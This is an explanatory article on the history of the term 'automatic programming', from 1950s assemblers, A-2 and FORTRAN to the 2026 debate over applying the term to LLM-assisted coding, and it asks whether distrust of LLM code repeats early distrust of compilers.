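# Automatic programming: the history of the term and whether it fits code written by large language models

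## What does "automatic programming" mean, and what is disputed?

Automatic programming means getting a machine to do part of what currently counts as programming. Since the 1940s, people have used the phrase for very different systems, including programs that translate symbols into machine instructions and artificial intelligence systems that search for a program to fit a description. Since the early 2020s, some have also used it for generating code with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text and code that produces its output one token, or small piece of text, at a time.

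A public argument about that last use began on 31 January 2026. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, who blogs as antirez, had proposed "automatic programming" as the name for writing software with an LLM under close human guidance. He wanted to distinguish it from "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term of February 2025 for having an LLM write software while paying little or no attention to the code. The user dvrp (2026) posted the essay, *Automatic Programming*, to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where commenters objected to the name. jll29 recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s the term had referred to compiler construction. layer8 wrote, "If you have to control and steer something, it's not automatic." satisfice thought the practice was no more automatic than compiling, and keyle saw no need for a new term, since "It's called programming." But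 a programmer who keeps a public notebook copied part of the essay into a note, *Automatic Programming* (2026), and liked the term because "vibe coding" did not describe work in which the person cares about the methods as well as the result.

Researchers had by then been applying the term to LLMs for some years, with little dispute. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023) treats automatic programming as one continuous field, whose main method moved from logical deduction to genetic and evolutionary search and then to LLMs. In *Automatic Programming*, Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) apply the term to LLM tools such as GitHub Copilot and to "low-code" platforms, on which people assemble an application largely from ready-made parts. However, in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) confirm jll29's recollection that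 in the 1950s "automatic programming" meant what people now call compilation.

### One small task, from machine code to coding agents

The tools in this dispute differ in how much of the programmer's work they take over. The task of adding two numbers and printing the sum illustrates the differences.

A processor carries out instructions that are themselves numbers, and a program in that form is machine code. Ellard (1994), in *MIPS Assembly Language Programming*, a course book on the MIPS family of processors, gives the example of the number 02918020, in base 16. It makes the processor add the contents of registers 20 and 17 (registers are small stores inside the processor) and put the result in register 16. In binary the number falls into six fields:

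```
000000 10100 10001 10000 00000 100000
```

The opening zeros mark an instruction that works on registers. The next three fields are 20, 17 and 16 in binary. Addition makes no use of the fifth field, and the last one selects addition from among the possible operations. All this only adds. Printing takes three more instructions, so if the two numbers already sit in registers 20 and 17, the whole task on SPIM, a program that simulates a MIPS computer, comes to this:

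```
02918020
00102021
34020001
0000000C
```

At this level the person supplies every digit.

An assembler lets the person write symbols instead. Assembly language is the symbolic form of machine code, and the assembler is the program that turns it into the numbers. The same four instructions then look like this:

```
add  $16, $20, $17    # add the two numbers
move $4, $16          # put the sum where the print service expects it
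li   $2, 1            # select "print an integer"
syscall               # call the service
```

The assembler also keeps track of addresses. Suppose the two numbers are in memory, and the programmer has named their locations `first` and `second`. Larus explains in *Assemblers, Linkers, and the SPIM Simulator* that an assembler typically reads the program twice. On the first pass it records each name and its address in a table, and on the second it writes out the machine code, using the table to replace names with addresses. It needs both passes because a program may use a name before defining it. The programmer still decides on the steps and the registers, though the assembler does a little of this work too. MIPS processors have no `move` instruction, so when the programmer writes one, the assembler substitutes an addition of zero.

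A compiler takes over much more. It translates a whole program from one defined language into another, usually machine code or assembly. In the language C the person writes roughly

```
printf("%d\n", a + b);
```

and the compiler picks the registers, orders the instructions and arranges the call to the library routine that prints. Larus measures the difference on a slightly larger routine, which adds up the squares of the numbers from 0 to 100 and prints the total. It takes 11 lines of C, 31 lines of assembly with named addresses, and 24 machine instructions. Larus wrote only the C, and a compiler and an assembler produced the rest.

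Larus defines a compiler's output as an "equivalent" program. The compiler can choose how the machine does the job, but the finished program may behave only as the source program allows, a property known as meaning preservation. A source program can allow a surprising range of behavior. Ellard points out that in eight-bit signed arithmetic 127 plus 1 comes out as −128, because the true answer does not fit in the space. MIPS has one addition instruction that signals an error when a sum overflows like this, and another that carries on with the wrong number. An assembly programmer has to choose between them, but a C programmer just writes a plus sign, and in Larus's example the compiler emitted the instruction that carries on. The rules of C permit this because they leave the result of such an overflow undefined.

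A code generator also follows fixed rules, but it starts from a model, grammar, table or template and writes source code. For the sum, a person might fill in a form with two whole-number inputs, one output and the formula `first + second`. The generator copies these entries into a template that already holds the code for reading and printing numbers, and an ordinary compiler then compiles the result. Whoever wrote the template had already done most of the programming.

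The person's entries on that form are close to a specification, which states what a program must do and sometimes how. *Dr. Boot* (2025) lists several kinds: formal specifications, pairs of inputs and outputs, demonstrations, and an existing program whose behavior the new one should match. Program synthesis means finding a program that satisfies a specification, by proof, search or learning. Specifications are harder to get right than they look. The example "given 2 and 2, print 4" fits both addition and multiplication, so a second example, such as "given 2 and 3, print 5", is needed to rule out multiplication. The formula "for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, print *a* + *b*" removes that ambiguity, but read strictly, it requires the right answer for numbers of any size, which the four MIPS instructions above cannot deliver. Lyu and colleagues observe that software engineers are reluctant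 to write formal specifications, and that large systems usually have none.

With an LLM the person can write the request in English: "Write a program that adds two numbers and prints the sum." That sentence leaves open the programming language, whether the numbers are whole, where they come from, and what should appear on the screen besides the answer. The model's output has to settle all of it somehow. A plausible result, in the language Python, is

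```
a = float(input("First number: "))
b = float(input("Second number: "))
print(a + b)
```

Here the keyboard input, the two prompts and the use of decimal numbers all came from the model. A user who types 2 and 3 will see 5.0, which may not be what the person wanted. *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) presents English requests as the latest step in a long move away from machine code, and warns that natural language is ambiguous and underspecified, which makes the resulting code hard to control precisely. The same request can also produce a different program another time, because at the usual settings each token is chosen partly at random. The output is still source code, which a compiler must then translate or an interpreter must execute directly.

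A coding agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run programs and tests, and correct its work. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) studies a simple version, in which models of between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) used compiler feedback to revise their code. An agent with the adding task could run its program on 2 and 3, get 5.0, and change the code to print 5. Whether it should depends on what the person meant, which a compiler cannot check. Some people therefore write much more than one sentence. In dvrp's thread, a commenter, dugmartin, described spending hours on a specification, with seven or eight rounds of AI review for the requirements and as many for the plan, before the agent carried out the plan in about 20 minutes.

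### Two reference definitions

Wikipedia currently defines automatic programming as programming in which "some mechanism generates a computer program", so that human programmers can write at a higher level of abstraction. Its editors have tagged the definition as circular. The complaint seems fair, because the definition explains one kind of programming in terms of programming and programs. "Some mechanism" also excludes almost nothing, since assemblers, compilers, template fillers and LLMs all generate programs. The part about human programmers is more informative, because it implies that somebody is still writing code, only at a higher level. That fits a C programmer well enough, but it fits the person who typed the English request above only if the request counts as code, which is one of the points in dispute.

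The other definition comes from Ershov's entry *Automatic programming* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*. Ershov defines the term as the use of computers to produce programs automatically from a description "closer to the original formulation of the problem", and adds that its meaning has changed over time. Originally, by Ershov's account, a person wrote the algorithm, or step-by-step method, in an algorithmic language, and the computer translated it into machine code. Later, the person gave only a compact description of a problem from some fixed class, and the computer worked out the algorithm. "At present (the 1970s)", Ershov writes, people were extending the term to cover a much wider language for stating problems, not limited to one class, with a proof that the resulting algorithm was correct.

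This definition is the more useful of the two because "closer" is a comparison. Assembly language is closer to the adding problem than binary is, but further from it than C, so what qualifies depends on where the programmer starts. In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas drew a harsher conclusion from similar history. He argued that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. Ershov's 1970s meaning is the hardest to apply to an LLM. An LLM does offer a wide language for stating problems, but its code doesn't come with a proof of correctness unless somebody asks for one.

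Neither definition specifies how much a person may steer the process before it stops being automatic, so neither helps with layer8's objection. Ershov's definition uses the word "automatically" without explaining it, and the volunteer editors' definition leaves the word out.

### Three questions under one name

Much of the disagreement in dvrp's thread comes from treating three separate questions as one, though it appears to be only about whether a label fits.

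What the term has meant is a historical question that can be answered from old papers, manuals and memoirs. Both jll29, who pointed to compiler construction, and Ershov, who described how the term's meaning shifted, made claims about this history.

Evidence about what LLMs do when someone asks them for a program comes from how the models work and from tests of their output, not from how people used the term "automatic programming" in 1955. It includes whether the same request produces the same code twice, whether the code keeps to what the person asked for, and how much correction it needs along the way.

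Facts alone cannot settle what the term should mean now, because that also depends on what people want the name for. Sanfilippo wanted a name that would separate careful work from careless work, while layer8 cared most that "automatic" should keep its everyday meaning. Another commenter, keyle, doubted that a change of tools calls for a change of name.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unresolved. Even if jll29 is entirely right about the 1950s, Sanfilippo could keep the term, since by Ershov's account its meaning had changed at least twice by the 1970s. Researchers now routinely use the term for LLMs, but that doesn't show that an LLM resembles a compiler in any way that matters.

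The comment from satisfice, for example, combines a technical comparison (working with an LLM is like compiling, a form of high-level programming) with a judgment about usage (compiling is not automatic programming). One can accept the comparison without the judgment, which conflicts with the historical record. Programmers in the 1950s called compiling "automatic programming", so the comparison would have given them a reason to accept the term for work with an LLM.

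## What did the term mean in the 1940s and 1950s?

Programmers in the 1950s used the term "automatic programming" for more than compiling. In 1954 it also covered assemblers, programs that fetched ready-made pieces of code, and programs that made one computer behave like another. So jll29's recollection that the term referred to compiler construction fits the end of the decade better than the middle. Usage in the 1940s is harder to establish because the main evidence is a paper of uncertain date.

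### Gorn's paper

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) describes the oldest discussion of automatic programming he knew of, a paper by the mathematician Saul Gorn titled "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?" According to Parnas, Gorn wrote it in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army weapons-testing site, and concluded that it was feasible. At the time, programmers punched their instructions as holes in paper tape. Gorn proposed that they write short codes such as CLA and let the computer punch the holes. Parnas points out that people would now call a program that does this an assembler.

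The date and the place do not fit together well. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biographical page *Saul Gorn*, Gorn worked at Wright Field in Ohio until 1951, then moved to Aberdeen, and left for the University of Pennsylvania in 1955. If he wrote the paper at Aberdeen, it would date from the early 1950s. In a tribute on the same page, former student Richard Wexelblat remembered Gorn as already at Aberdeen "when ENIAC came along", which would allow an earlier date, but Wexelblat asked readers to treat the tribute as "reminiscence, not history". The early 1950s seem somewhat more likely, because the biography gives dates for Gorn's jobs and Parnas was writing decades later.

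By 1954 Gorn wanted more than an assembler. *A Survey of Automatic Coding Techniques for Digital Computers* (Jones, 1954), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes his plan for a "universal code". Aberdeen had three large computers, each with its own instructions. Under Gorn's plan, people would write a problem once, in a notation close to a flow chart, and each machine would have its own translator.

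Other pioneers of the time mostly spoke of "automatic coding", or its French and German counterparts. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976), which studied about twenty early languages, largely from unpublished papers, reports this usage among inventors who worked before Grace Hopper's first compiler of 1952.

### What carried the name by 1954

John Backus, who led the IBM team behind the language FORTRAN, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that to many programmers in 1954, automatic programming meant no more than what an assembler does. One such system, for a computer called MIDAC, existed mainly to let people use symbolic addresses and decimal numbers.

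To others, the term meant fetching subroutines. A subroutine is a piece of code for a standard job, such as finding a square root. Programmers kept tested subroutines in libraries but could not simply copy one into a new program, because its instructions referred to particular addresses in the computer's storage. Somebody had to change those addresses to suit the new program, and a computer could do this faster and with fewer mistakes. Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, credits Wheeler, Wilkes and Gill in England with the first organised subroutine library, for the EDSAC computer in 1951.

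The most popular systems, by Backus's account, were interpreters. An interpreter reads one made-up instruction, carries it out with a subroutine, and goes on to the next, without ever producing a separate program in machine code. To the user it looks like a different and more convenient computer. *The M.I.T. Systems of Automatic Coding* (Adams, 1954) describes an interpreter that the staff of MIT's Digital Computer Laboratory wrote in 1953 for a two-week course. MIT's real machine, Whirlwind, worked in binary with 16-bit words, which were too short for most scientific calculation. The 105 students saw a "Summer Session computer" with 28-bit words, which accepted both whole numbers and decimals, stopped at almost any likely mistake, and gave hardly any sign that the hardware was binary.

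This was automatic programming in the sense that it automated part of what then counted as programming, even though it produced no program. Programmers spent much of their day making up for what the hardware lacked. Many machines had no built-in way to handle floating-point numbers (numbers with a fraction and an exponent) or to step through a list, so programmers wrote code for these tasks again and again.

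Hopper's 1955 classification includes interpreters, compilers and "generative routines" as separate classes. Her example of a generative routine is Betty Holberton's sort generator for the UNIVAC computer. A user specified the size of the items and the position of the field to sort by, and the generator produced a matching sorting program. Holberton finished the generator in 1951, and Hopper calls it the first major automatic routine to be completed.

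Outside the United States, similar work went on under other names. At Manchester, Alick Glennie wrote a system called AUTOCODE in about three months of spare time in 1952. It translated expressions such as *ab* + *cd* + *ef* into machine code, but it could not handle parentheses or products of three or more quantities, and its users still had to know which part of the processor held the result. Knuth and Trabb Pardo count it as the first real compiler. Backus disagrees, and could not recognise their sample of it as algebraic. R. A. Brooker's later Mark I Autocode hid much more of the machine's workings from its users. From 1955, customers of a service at Manchester used it to write their own programs, which they sent in by post. In the Soviet Union, researchers called their systems "programming programs". Ershov, whose encyclopedia definition was discussed earlier, began designing one in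 December 1954.

### What the A-2 compiler took in and produced

Hopper's group at Remington Rand, the maker of UNIVAC, had its A-2 compiler in use by mid-November 1953. Jones explains that the operator supplied four magnetic tapes: the compiler, the programmer's statement of the problem, the library of subroutines, and a blank tape for the finished program.

The programmer stated the problem in a pseudo-code, a set of instructions that the hardware could not carry out directly. Most instructions filled one UNIVAC word of twelve characters, with three for the operation and three for each of three addresses. In the sample program that Knuth and Trabb Pardo wrote to illustrate A-2, an addition looks like this (with spaces between the parts):

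```
AA0 040 038 038
```

It means: take the number in location 40, add the number in location 38, and put the sum in location 38.

The compiler dealt with the pseudo-code in the following way.

1. It read in a block of 60 words and looked at the operation in the first instruction.
2. It found the subroutine for that operation in the library and recorded where the subroutine would begin in the finished program.
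3. It copied the subroutine word by word into the output, changing the addresses on the way to those that the programmer's instruction required.
4. It went on to the next instruction, and wrote the output to the blank tape whenever a block was full.

If a program used the same subroutine twice, the compiler copied it twice. The exceptions were the four basic floating-point operations, including the addition above, whose code stayed in storage for the whole run. When the finished program was too long for the space available, the compiler divided it into segments. Programmers could also add a few lines of their own machine code under the heading "OWN CODE".

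The output was a tape in machine code that ran without the compiler or the library. Jones gives the example of an optics program that traced twelve rays of light through seven surfaces. The programmer wrote 100 pseudo-instructions, and the finished program had about 1,000 machine instructions.

Accounts differ on how pleasant A-2 was to use. Jones, who worked from the manual of November 1953, presents the pseudo-code as brief and regular. Backus remembers that until May 1954 the input was a clumsy mixture of forms, including machine code. The reconstruction by Knuth and Trabb Pardo partly supports both. Its arithmetic is as neat as Jones suggests, but the programmer had to use UNIVAC's own instructions to test whether one number was larger than another, and printing a message took several extra lines. By 1955 Hopper's group had tidied up much of this.

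A-2 also left the programmer to break every formula into single operations and decide where to keep each intermediate result. People now expect more of a compiler, and Backus classes the early A-2 as largely a "subroutine-fixer". The word "compiler" fitted it well enough at the time, because to compile meant "to compose out of materials from other documents", according to a definition quoted by Knuth and Trabb Pardo.

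### Laning and Zierler's algebraic system

J. Halcombe Laning and Niel Zierler, of MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, had a very different system working on Whirlwind by May 1953. Their users typed equations. Adams gives an example that works out a long formula for every whole value of *y* from 15 to 30. With the formula left out, it runs:

```
  x=173.972,
  y=15,
1 z=(formula in x and y),
  PRINT y,z,
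  y=y+1,
  c=y-30.5,
  CP1,
  STOP,
```

The equals sign means "replaces", so `y=y+1` adds one to *y*. `CP1` sends the machine back to the equation numbered 1 if the last result was negative. When *y* reaches 31, *c* is 0.5, so the program goes on to `STOP`. The programmer chose 30.5 because a test against exactly zero could go wrong when the machine rounded decimal fractions to binary ones.

The system's translator turned each equation into a block of calls to a small set of standard subroutines and stored the blocks on a magnetic drum. During the run, the machine fetched one equation's block at a time and did the arithmetic through the interpreter that Whirlwind's other users already had. The system therefore both compiled and interpreted, and its users never handled a machine-code program. By Adams's estimate, it ran about ten times slower than an efficient program written by hand, partly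 because Laning and Zierler had started work on it when Whirlwind had only 1,024 words of storage.

Laning and Zierler's system required its users to know less than A-2 did. To compute (*b* + *c*) × *d* in A-2, a programmer wrote two instructions and chose a location for the sum, whereas in theirs the user just wrote the formula. Users could even type in differential equations, such as `Dx=y+1`, which the system solved step by step with a standard numerical method. Knuth and Trabb Pardo note that its manual was the first to address a complete novice. Backus calls the system "the world's first operating algebraic compiler". It was also the first translator that had to work out the structure of a formula as mathematicians write it, and Laning later admitted he had worried that somebody would type a reasonable expression that the system would analyse wrongly.

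### The symposium and the glossary

In May 1954 the US Office of Naval Research held a symposium called "Automatic Programming for Digital Computers". (Backus dates it to 13 and 14 May, though Adams's printed talk gives 12 May.) The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the proceedings lists 16 talks. Knuth and Trabb Pardo reckon that 97 per cent of the published text describes assemblers, interpreters and compilers of the A-2 type. They regard Laning and Zierler's system, in retrospect, as the biggest news of the meeting, but it got a few pages at the end of Adams's talk. He introduced it as experimental and "not widely used".

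The participants later misremembered how Laning and Zierler's system had influenced FORTRAN. Hopper said in 1956 that the description of the system had led to several others, including FORTRAN, and Backus believed for many years that a demonstration at MIT had given the FORTRAN group the idea of algebraic notation. In 1976, while preparing a historical paper, Backus got from Laning a copy of his own letter of 21 May 1954 asking to see the system. The letter showed that the FORTRAN project existed by then, and Backus's symposium paper with Harlan Herrick had already discussed algebraic input. But in the letter, which Knuth and Trabb Pardo quote, Backus also told Laning that the group had not yet done any programming or detailed planning.

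In that symposium paper Backus and Herrick imagined a programmer who supplied only the formulas, and perhaps a plan for moving the data, and demanded that the machine produce the results. They wrote that a programmer who was too insistent about this the following week would be "subject to psychiatric observation", but that people might listen the following year. They called what this programmer wanted an "elaborate automatic-programming system", so the term already covered systems that did not exist. But the meeting is good evidence only for American usage. Nobody there mentioned Glennie, or Konrad Zuse, who had designed an advanced programming language in Germany in 1945.

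Adams's talk was about "automatic coding", despite the symposium's title. Adams said the ultimate goal of automatic coding was presumably to make solving a problem on a computer as simple and efficient as possible. Adams wanted to make codes easier to learn, write and debug, to reduce the clerical work of punching tapes, pushing buttons and keeping logs, and to save computer time. Adams described the computer as the world's "cheapest and most reliable clerk", and one of the MIT systems wrote the laboratory's log of who had used the computer and when. Adams acknowledged that some of these aims conflict, because a system that saves the programmer effort tends to use more machine time. Adams also qualified the word "automatic", summing up the three MIT systems as "semi-automatic coding".

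Programmers knew that their vocabulary was in disorder. The programme of an MIT summer course, *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), includes a discussion of the meanings of words used in automatic coding, with a second session to continue it. In June 1954 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computing, tried to settle the matter. Hopper was in the chair, and Adams and Backus were among the members. Adams, Backus and colleagues (1954), in *First Glossary of Programming Terminology*, define the two terms separately:

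- **Automatic coding** is any technique that uses a computer to help bridge the gap between the "easiest" way of describing the steps of a solution and the "most efficient" final code for a given machine. Its two basic forms are compiling and interpreting.
- **Automatic programming** is any technique in which the computer is "used to help plan as well as to help code a problem".

The second definition is much broader. The committee defined programming as the whole process from the first question to the delivery of the results, including numerical analysis, the study of the surrounding system and the layout of the printed output. By these definitions, most of the systems at the symposium three weeks earlier had done automatic coding, so the organisers had misnamed the meeting.

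### Coding, programming and analysis

In a February 1955 talk, Hopper drew the boundaries more finely, dividing the work on every problem into six stages: analysis, programming, coding, debugging, production running and evaluation. In analysis, a mathematician chooses a method of approximation and sets limits on error, or a business specialist writes out a procedure that covers every eventuality. A programmer then adapts the method or procedure to a particular computer and draws detailed flow charts, which a coder turns into instructions. Hopper said that automatic coding "comes into its own" at the coding stage, where it might one day replace the coder or free the coder to become a programmer. It also shortens debugging, because a program that a tested compiler assembles from tested parts should contain no coding mistakes, only mistakes in the original statement of the problem.

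Hopper wrote of the first stage, "The process of analysis cannot be assisted by the computer itself." Automatic coding could show analysts which tested subroutines already existed, but it could not define a problem or adapt it to a machine. It removed "the clerical part of the job". She estimated that coding and debugging took 15 per cent of the time needed to prepare a problem, and everything before them took 85 per cent. Her claim for the new methods was therefore fairly modest, even though they could cut the step from flow chart to running program from weeks to minutes.

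By 1954, two systems already did some of the mathematical work that Hopper assigned to the analyst. Jones reports that Harry Kahrimanian of Remington Rand had written a UNIVAC program that differentiated formulas symbolically. It found the first eight derivatives of *a* sin³(*bx*⁴) in 17 seconds and produced its answers in a pseudo-code that, after a further translation, A-2 could turn into a program. Jones considered this a step beyond automatic coding as people then understood it. With Laning and Zierler's system, a user could type in a differential equation and leave the method of approximation to the system. Neither case refutes Hopper's larger point, because a person still had to decide which equations described the problem. But because the machine did part of the mathematics, these two systems have a better claim to the name "automatic programming", on the committee's definition, than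 most of those at the symposium.

Few people kept the two terms apart in practice. Jones did, and promised at the start of the thesis always to distinguish "program" from "code", but drew the line in a slightly different place. For Jones, programming meant analysing a problem into logical blocks and drawing the flow chart. This included much of what Hopper called analysis and left out coding, which the ACM committee counted as part of programming. Backus and Herrick used "automatic programming" to mean the translation of formulas. Hopper spoke of "automatic coding" for nearly all of the 1955 talk, then warned in the last paragraph that "automatic programming" did not yet let anyone walk up to a computer, ask for the payroll checks and push a button. It would therefore be unwise to read much into which term a writer of the 1950s used. The distinction is useful mainly as a record of what careful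 people thought the machine was doing.

The field was eventually organised around a different idea, that people should be able to write programs in the notation of their own subject. Jones expected accountants, engineers and executives each to have a pseudo-code close to their everyday work, with a translator for each. Hopper predicted that at least two pseudo-codes would be in common use, one close to mathematical symbolism and one for business that would "approximate plain English". In 1959 Alan Perlis, whose group had built an algebraic compiler called IT, defined automatic programming in terms of translation from problem-oriented languages, which are designed around a kind of problem instead of a particular machine. Taken strictly, this definition excludes the assemblers of 1954 and the interpreters that imitated a more convenient computer, and it makes Laning and Zierler's system central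 to the subject instead of marginal.

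## Why did programmers distrust the first systems, and what changed their minds?

Programmers in 1954 distrusted automatic programming mainly because the systems they had tried were slow. FORTRAN, which IBM released in April 1957, won many of them over because its programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones and cost much less to prepare. Some people who defend LLM-generated code now cite this as a precedent, but distrust of that code only partly resembles the distrust of 1954.

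### The skeptics of 1954

Backus recalls that all the early systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, usually because they did floating-point arithmetic with subroutines. Programmers had also found it hard to organize loops and adjust addresses efficiently by hand, and concluded that no machine could do it for them.

Publicity made matters worse, because some promoters talked as if their systems had "almost human abilities" to understand what the user wanted. The systems often turned out to be clumsy programs for clerical tasks, full of exceptions and hard to use. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1980), Backus calls such promoters "purveyors of snake oil". He also blames the programmers, describing them as a "priesthood" who welcomed help with drudgery but scorned any plan to let outsiders program. He cites a paper from the 1954 symposium, which reported that many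 professional users had strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers.

Backus was recalling skeptics who had scorned his own project more than twenty years earlier, and he admits that his impressions are "definitely biased". But others at a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages remembered much the same. JAN Lee, who chaired the session on FORTRAN, admitted that he still resisted algebraic languages in 1959. Aaron Finerman, a self-described "skeptical manager at the time", recalled in a question printed in *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* that FORTRAN had met a "skeptical if not hostile audience".

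Backus said in the talk printed as *Transcript of Presentation* (1978) that the skeptics' attitude was "not really unreasonable", because other groups had described their systems in rosy terms and left out the restrictions. He added that he had written one of the slow systems himself.

### Why IBM paid for FORTRAN

The case for FORTRAN was economic. By Backus's account, the programmers at a computer center usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal, programmers accounted for half of the total and debugging for up to another quarter, which gives Backus's figure of as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. Cheaper computers would increase that share. Backus proposed the project to his manager, Cuthbert Hurd, in late 1953, and Hurd approved it.

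IBM's next large computer, the 704, made the job much harder. It had built-in floating-point arithmetic, about ten times faster than the old subroutines, and built-in index registers, which help a program step through a list. Earlier systems had existed largely to supply these features. Their slow arithmetic had also made other inefficiencies less noticeable. If a program on an older machine spent 90 seconds on floating-point arithmetic and 10 on housekeeping, such as counting loops and working out addresses, a translator that doubled the housekeeping time would add only 10 per cent to the running time. With arithmetic ten times faster, the same program would take 19 seconds without the extra housekeeping and 29 with it, about 50 per cent longer. The real gap could be wider, because a skilled programmer could use the index registers to speed up the housekeeping as well.

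Backus believed that if FORTRAN's programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones in its first months, customers might well reject it. His group therefore put most of its effort into the translator and, as he remembers it, made up the language as they went along. In late 1954 and early 1955, he and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. Most listeners did not believe that the translator would produce efficient programs. They also had some reason to doubt the schedule, because the group said the translator would be ready in about six months and kept saying so for the next two years.

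### What the translator did with one statement

Backus's 1958 conference paper, *Automatic Programming*, introduces the language with a formula for one root of a quadratic equation. The same example appears in an earlier paper by Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, where the statement reads:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

One asterisk means multiplication and two mean "to the power of". `SQRTF` is a square-root routine from the library. The whole program for this calculation was this line, which the programmer typed onto a punched card.

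The translator scanned the formula once and gave each operation a level number. Carrying out the operations in the order of these numbers would respect the parentheses and the ordinary rules of algebra. Before it produced any instructions, it checked the levels for repeated calculations and for changes of order that would save trips to storage. The finished program did roughly this:

1. Divide B by 2 and keep the result.
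2. Multiply that result by itself, and subtract A times C.
3. Take the square root.
4. Subtract the result of step 1, divide by A, and store the answer as ROOT.

The statement contains `B/2.0` twice, but the program calculated it only once. It also squared the number with a single multiplication, which was faster than calling the general routine for powers. If the programmer had written the exponent as `2.0` instead of `2`, the translator would have had to use the slower routine.

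The A-2 compiler had left this planning to the programmer. But Backus and colleagues considered formulas the easier part of the job, and most of the translator dealt with other things, especially loops and tables of numbers. To find the entry in row I and column J of a table, a program can multiply J by the length of a column and add I. A good programmer going through a table in order would avoid the multiplication by adding a fixed distance to the position of the previous entry. The translator used this shortcut wherever a `DO` statement, FORTRAN's command for repetition, controlled the row and column numbers. It also first wrote each program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. Later stages fitted the program to the three real ones, using a random simulation to estimate which parts would run most often.

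### The figures of 1958

By 1958 Backus could report on more than a year of FORTRAN use. He was describing his employer's product, and some of his figures have better support than others.

Backus's figure for the labor of building the FORTRAN translator is his most reliable, since his own group did the work. It took about 18 man-years over two and a half years to produce a program of about 25,000 instructions. Alan Perlis, whose simpler IT compiler was running earlier, used to ask in talks why FORTRAN had taken 25 man-years when one of his graduate students had written an IT compiler in a summer. This annoyed Backus, because most of the effort had gone into making the output efficient, which IT did not attempt.

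Backus's 1958 paper cites an April 1958 survey of 26 installations, over half of which used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. It also cites records of SHARE, the organization of 704 users, which listed some sixty installations, with 66 machines, equipped to use FORTRAN. "Recent reports" indicated that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for those machines, but Backus does not describe the reports, and in his summary he says only that this share is "thought to be" right. Haldar's blog post *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* makes a broader claim, that a 1958 survey found FORTRAN behind over half of all code running on IBM computers. Backus's figure covered only the 704. He wrote that some 265 installations of the smaller IBM 650 had also asked for FORTRAN translators, but that nobody knew how much they used them.

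The cost figures came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, because most installations kept no accurate records. The company calculated that each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with symbolic code (assembly language). The comparison is broadly reasonable because the two methods gave programs of about the same length. Programming and debugging in symbolic code usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem, so cutting them to a quarter would save roughly 40 to 55 per cent overall. The paper says users had found FORTRAN programs about as fast as hand-written ones, but it gives no speed measurements.

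Each FORTRAN statement produced about seven machine instructions on average, excluding library subroutines. The ratio ranged from about 4 to 20 across the first problems in the 1957 paper, and one job of 47 statements produced about 1,000 instructions. Its programmer, who had taken a one-day course, wrote the program in four hours, compared with an estimated three days by hand. Backus and colleagues warned that a case chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure of the system's usefulness.

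Ryckman's *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, from the 1978 conference, gives a valuable outside account from a customer, General Motors, which had used FORTRAN from the start. Within eight months, FORTRAN made up 40 per cent of the load on the company's 704. General Motors found that it had cut the cost of programming, compiling and debugging by a factor of two and a half, counting both people and computer time. This is a smaller gain than the Service Bureau's fourfold one, but still large. Much of the new work came from people outside the existing programming group, who could now write their own programs.

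FORTRAN had drawbacks. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, recall that the translator needed about a minute to compile a program containing only the word `STOP`. Programmers had to recompile the whole program after even a small correction. Ryckman remembered that this typically made programs of more than 300 or 400 statements too expensive to test. FORTRAN II, released in 1958, eased the problem by letting programmers compile parts of a program separately.

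Backus and Heising say opinion changed as people inspected the compiled programs, found them acceptable, and slowly used the system more. When Finerman asked in 1978 why acceptance had been so rapid, Backus said the main reason was economic. The two explanations are compatible, since inspection dealt with the main objection and the savings gave people a reason to switch.

### When compilers lost the name

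People seem to have stopped calling compilers "automatic programming" during the 1960s. In May 1959 *Communications of the ACM* printed a list of "automatic programming systems" that included FORTRAN alongside assemblers such as SAP, the 704's standard assembler. Sammet reproduces the list in *Programming Languages* (1969) but writes of "the subject that was then called automatic programming", and notes that many of the listed systems would not meet the book's criteria for a programming language.

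People most likely stopped calling compilers "automatic programming" because they had found more exact words. In 1954 "compiler" could mean a program that collected subroutines, and nobody at the symposium applied it to Laning and Zierler's system. The word's meaning changed quickly during the 1950s, and once it meant a translator for a whole language, compilers no longer had to share a name with assemblers. FORTRAN's success probably also mattered. When most people wrote their programs in a language like FORTRAN, turning a formula into machine instructions no longer seemed like part of the programmer's job, so a machine that did it was no longer automating programming.

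### Does distrust of LLMs repeat distrust of compilers?

Haldar writes that today's debate over LLMs is "of exactly the same shape" as the earlier one, and he describes objections about control and trust as well as speed. *Why Are We Still So Skeptical About LLMs?* (2025), a post on Stanford University's computer science site, makes a similar case. It argues that hardly anyone understands assembly language now and nobody minds, because higher-level languages do the job. LLMs are "the next level of abstraction", and skepticism about them "feels outdated". But the post also acknowledges that the user may have to fix some minor bugs in the generated script, whereas FORTRAN's users were supposed to correct the FORTRAN and compile it again, not repair the machine code.

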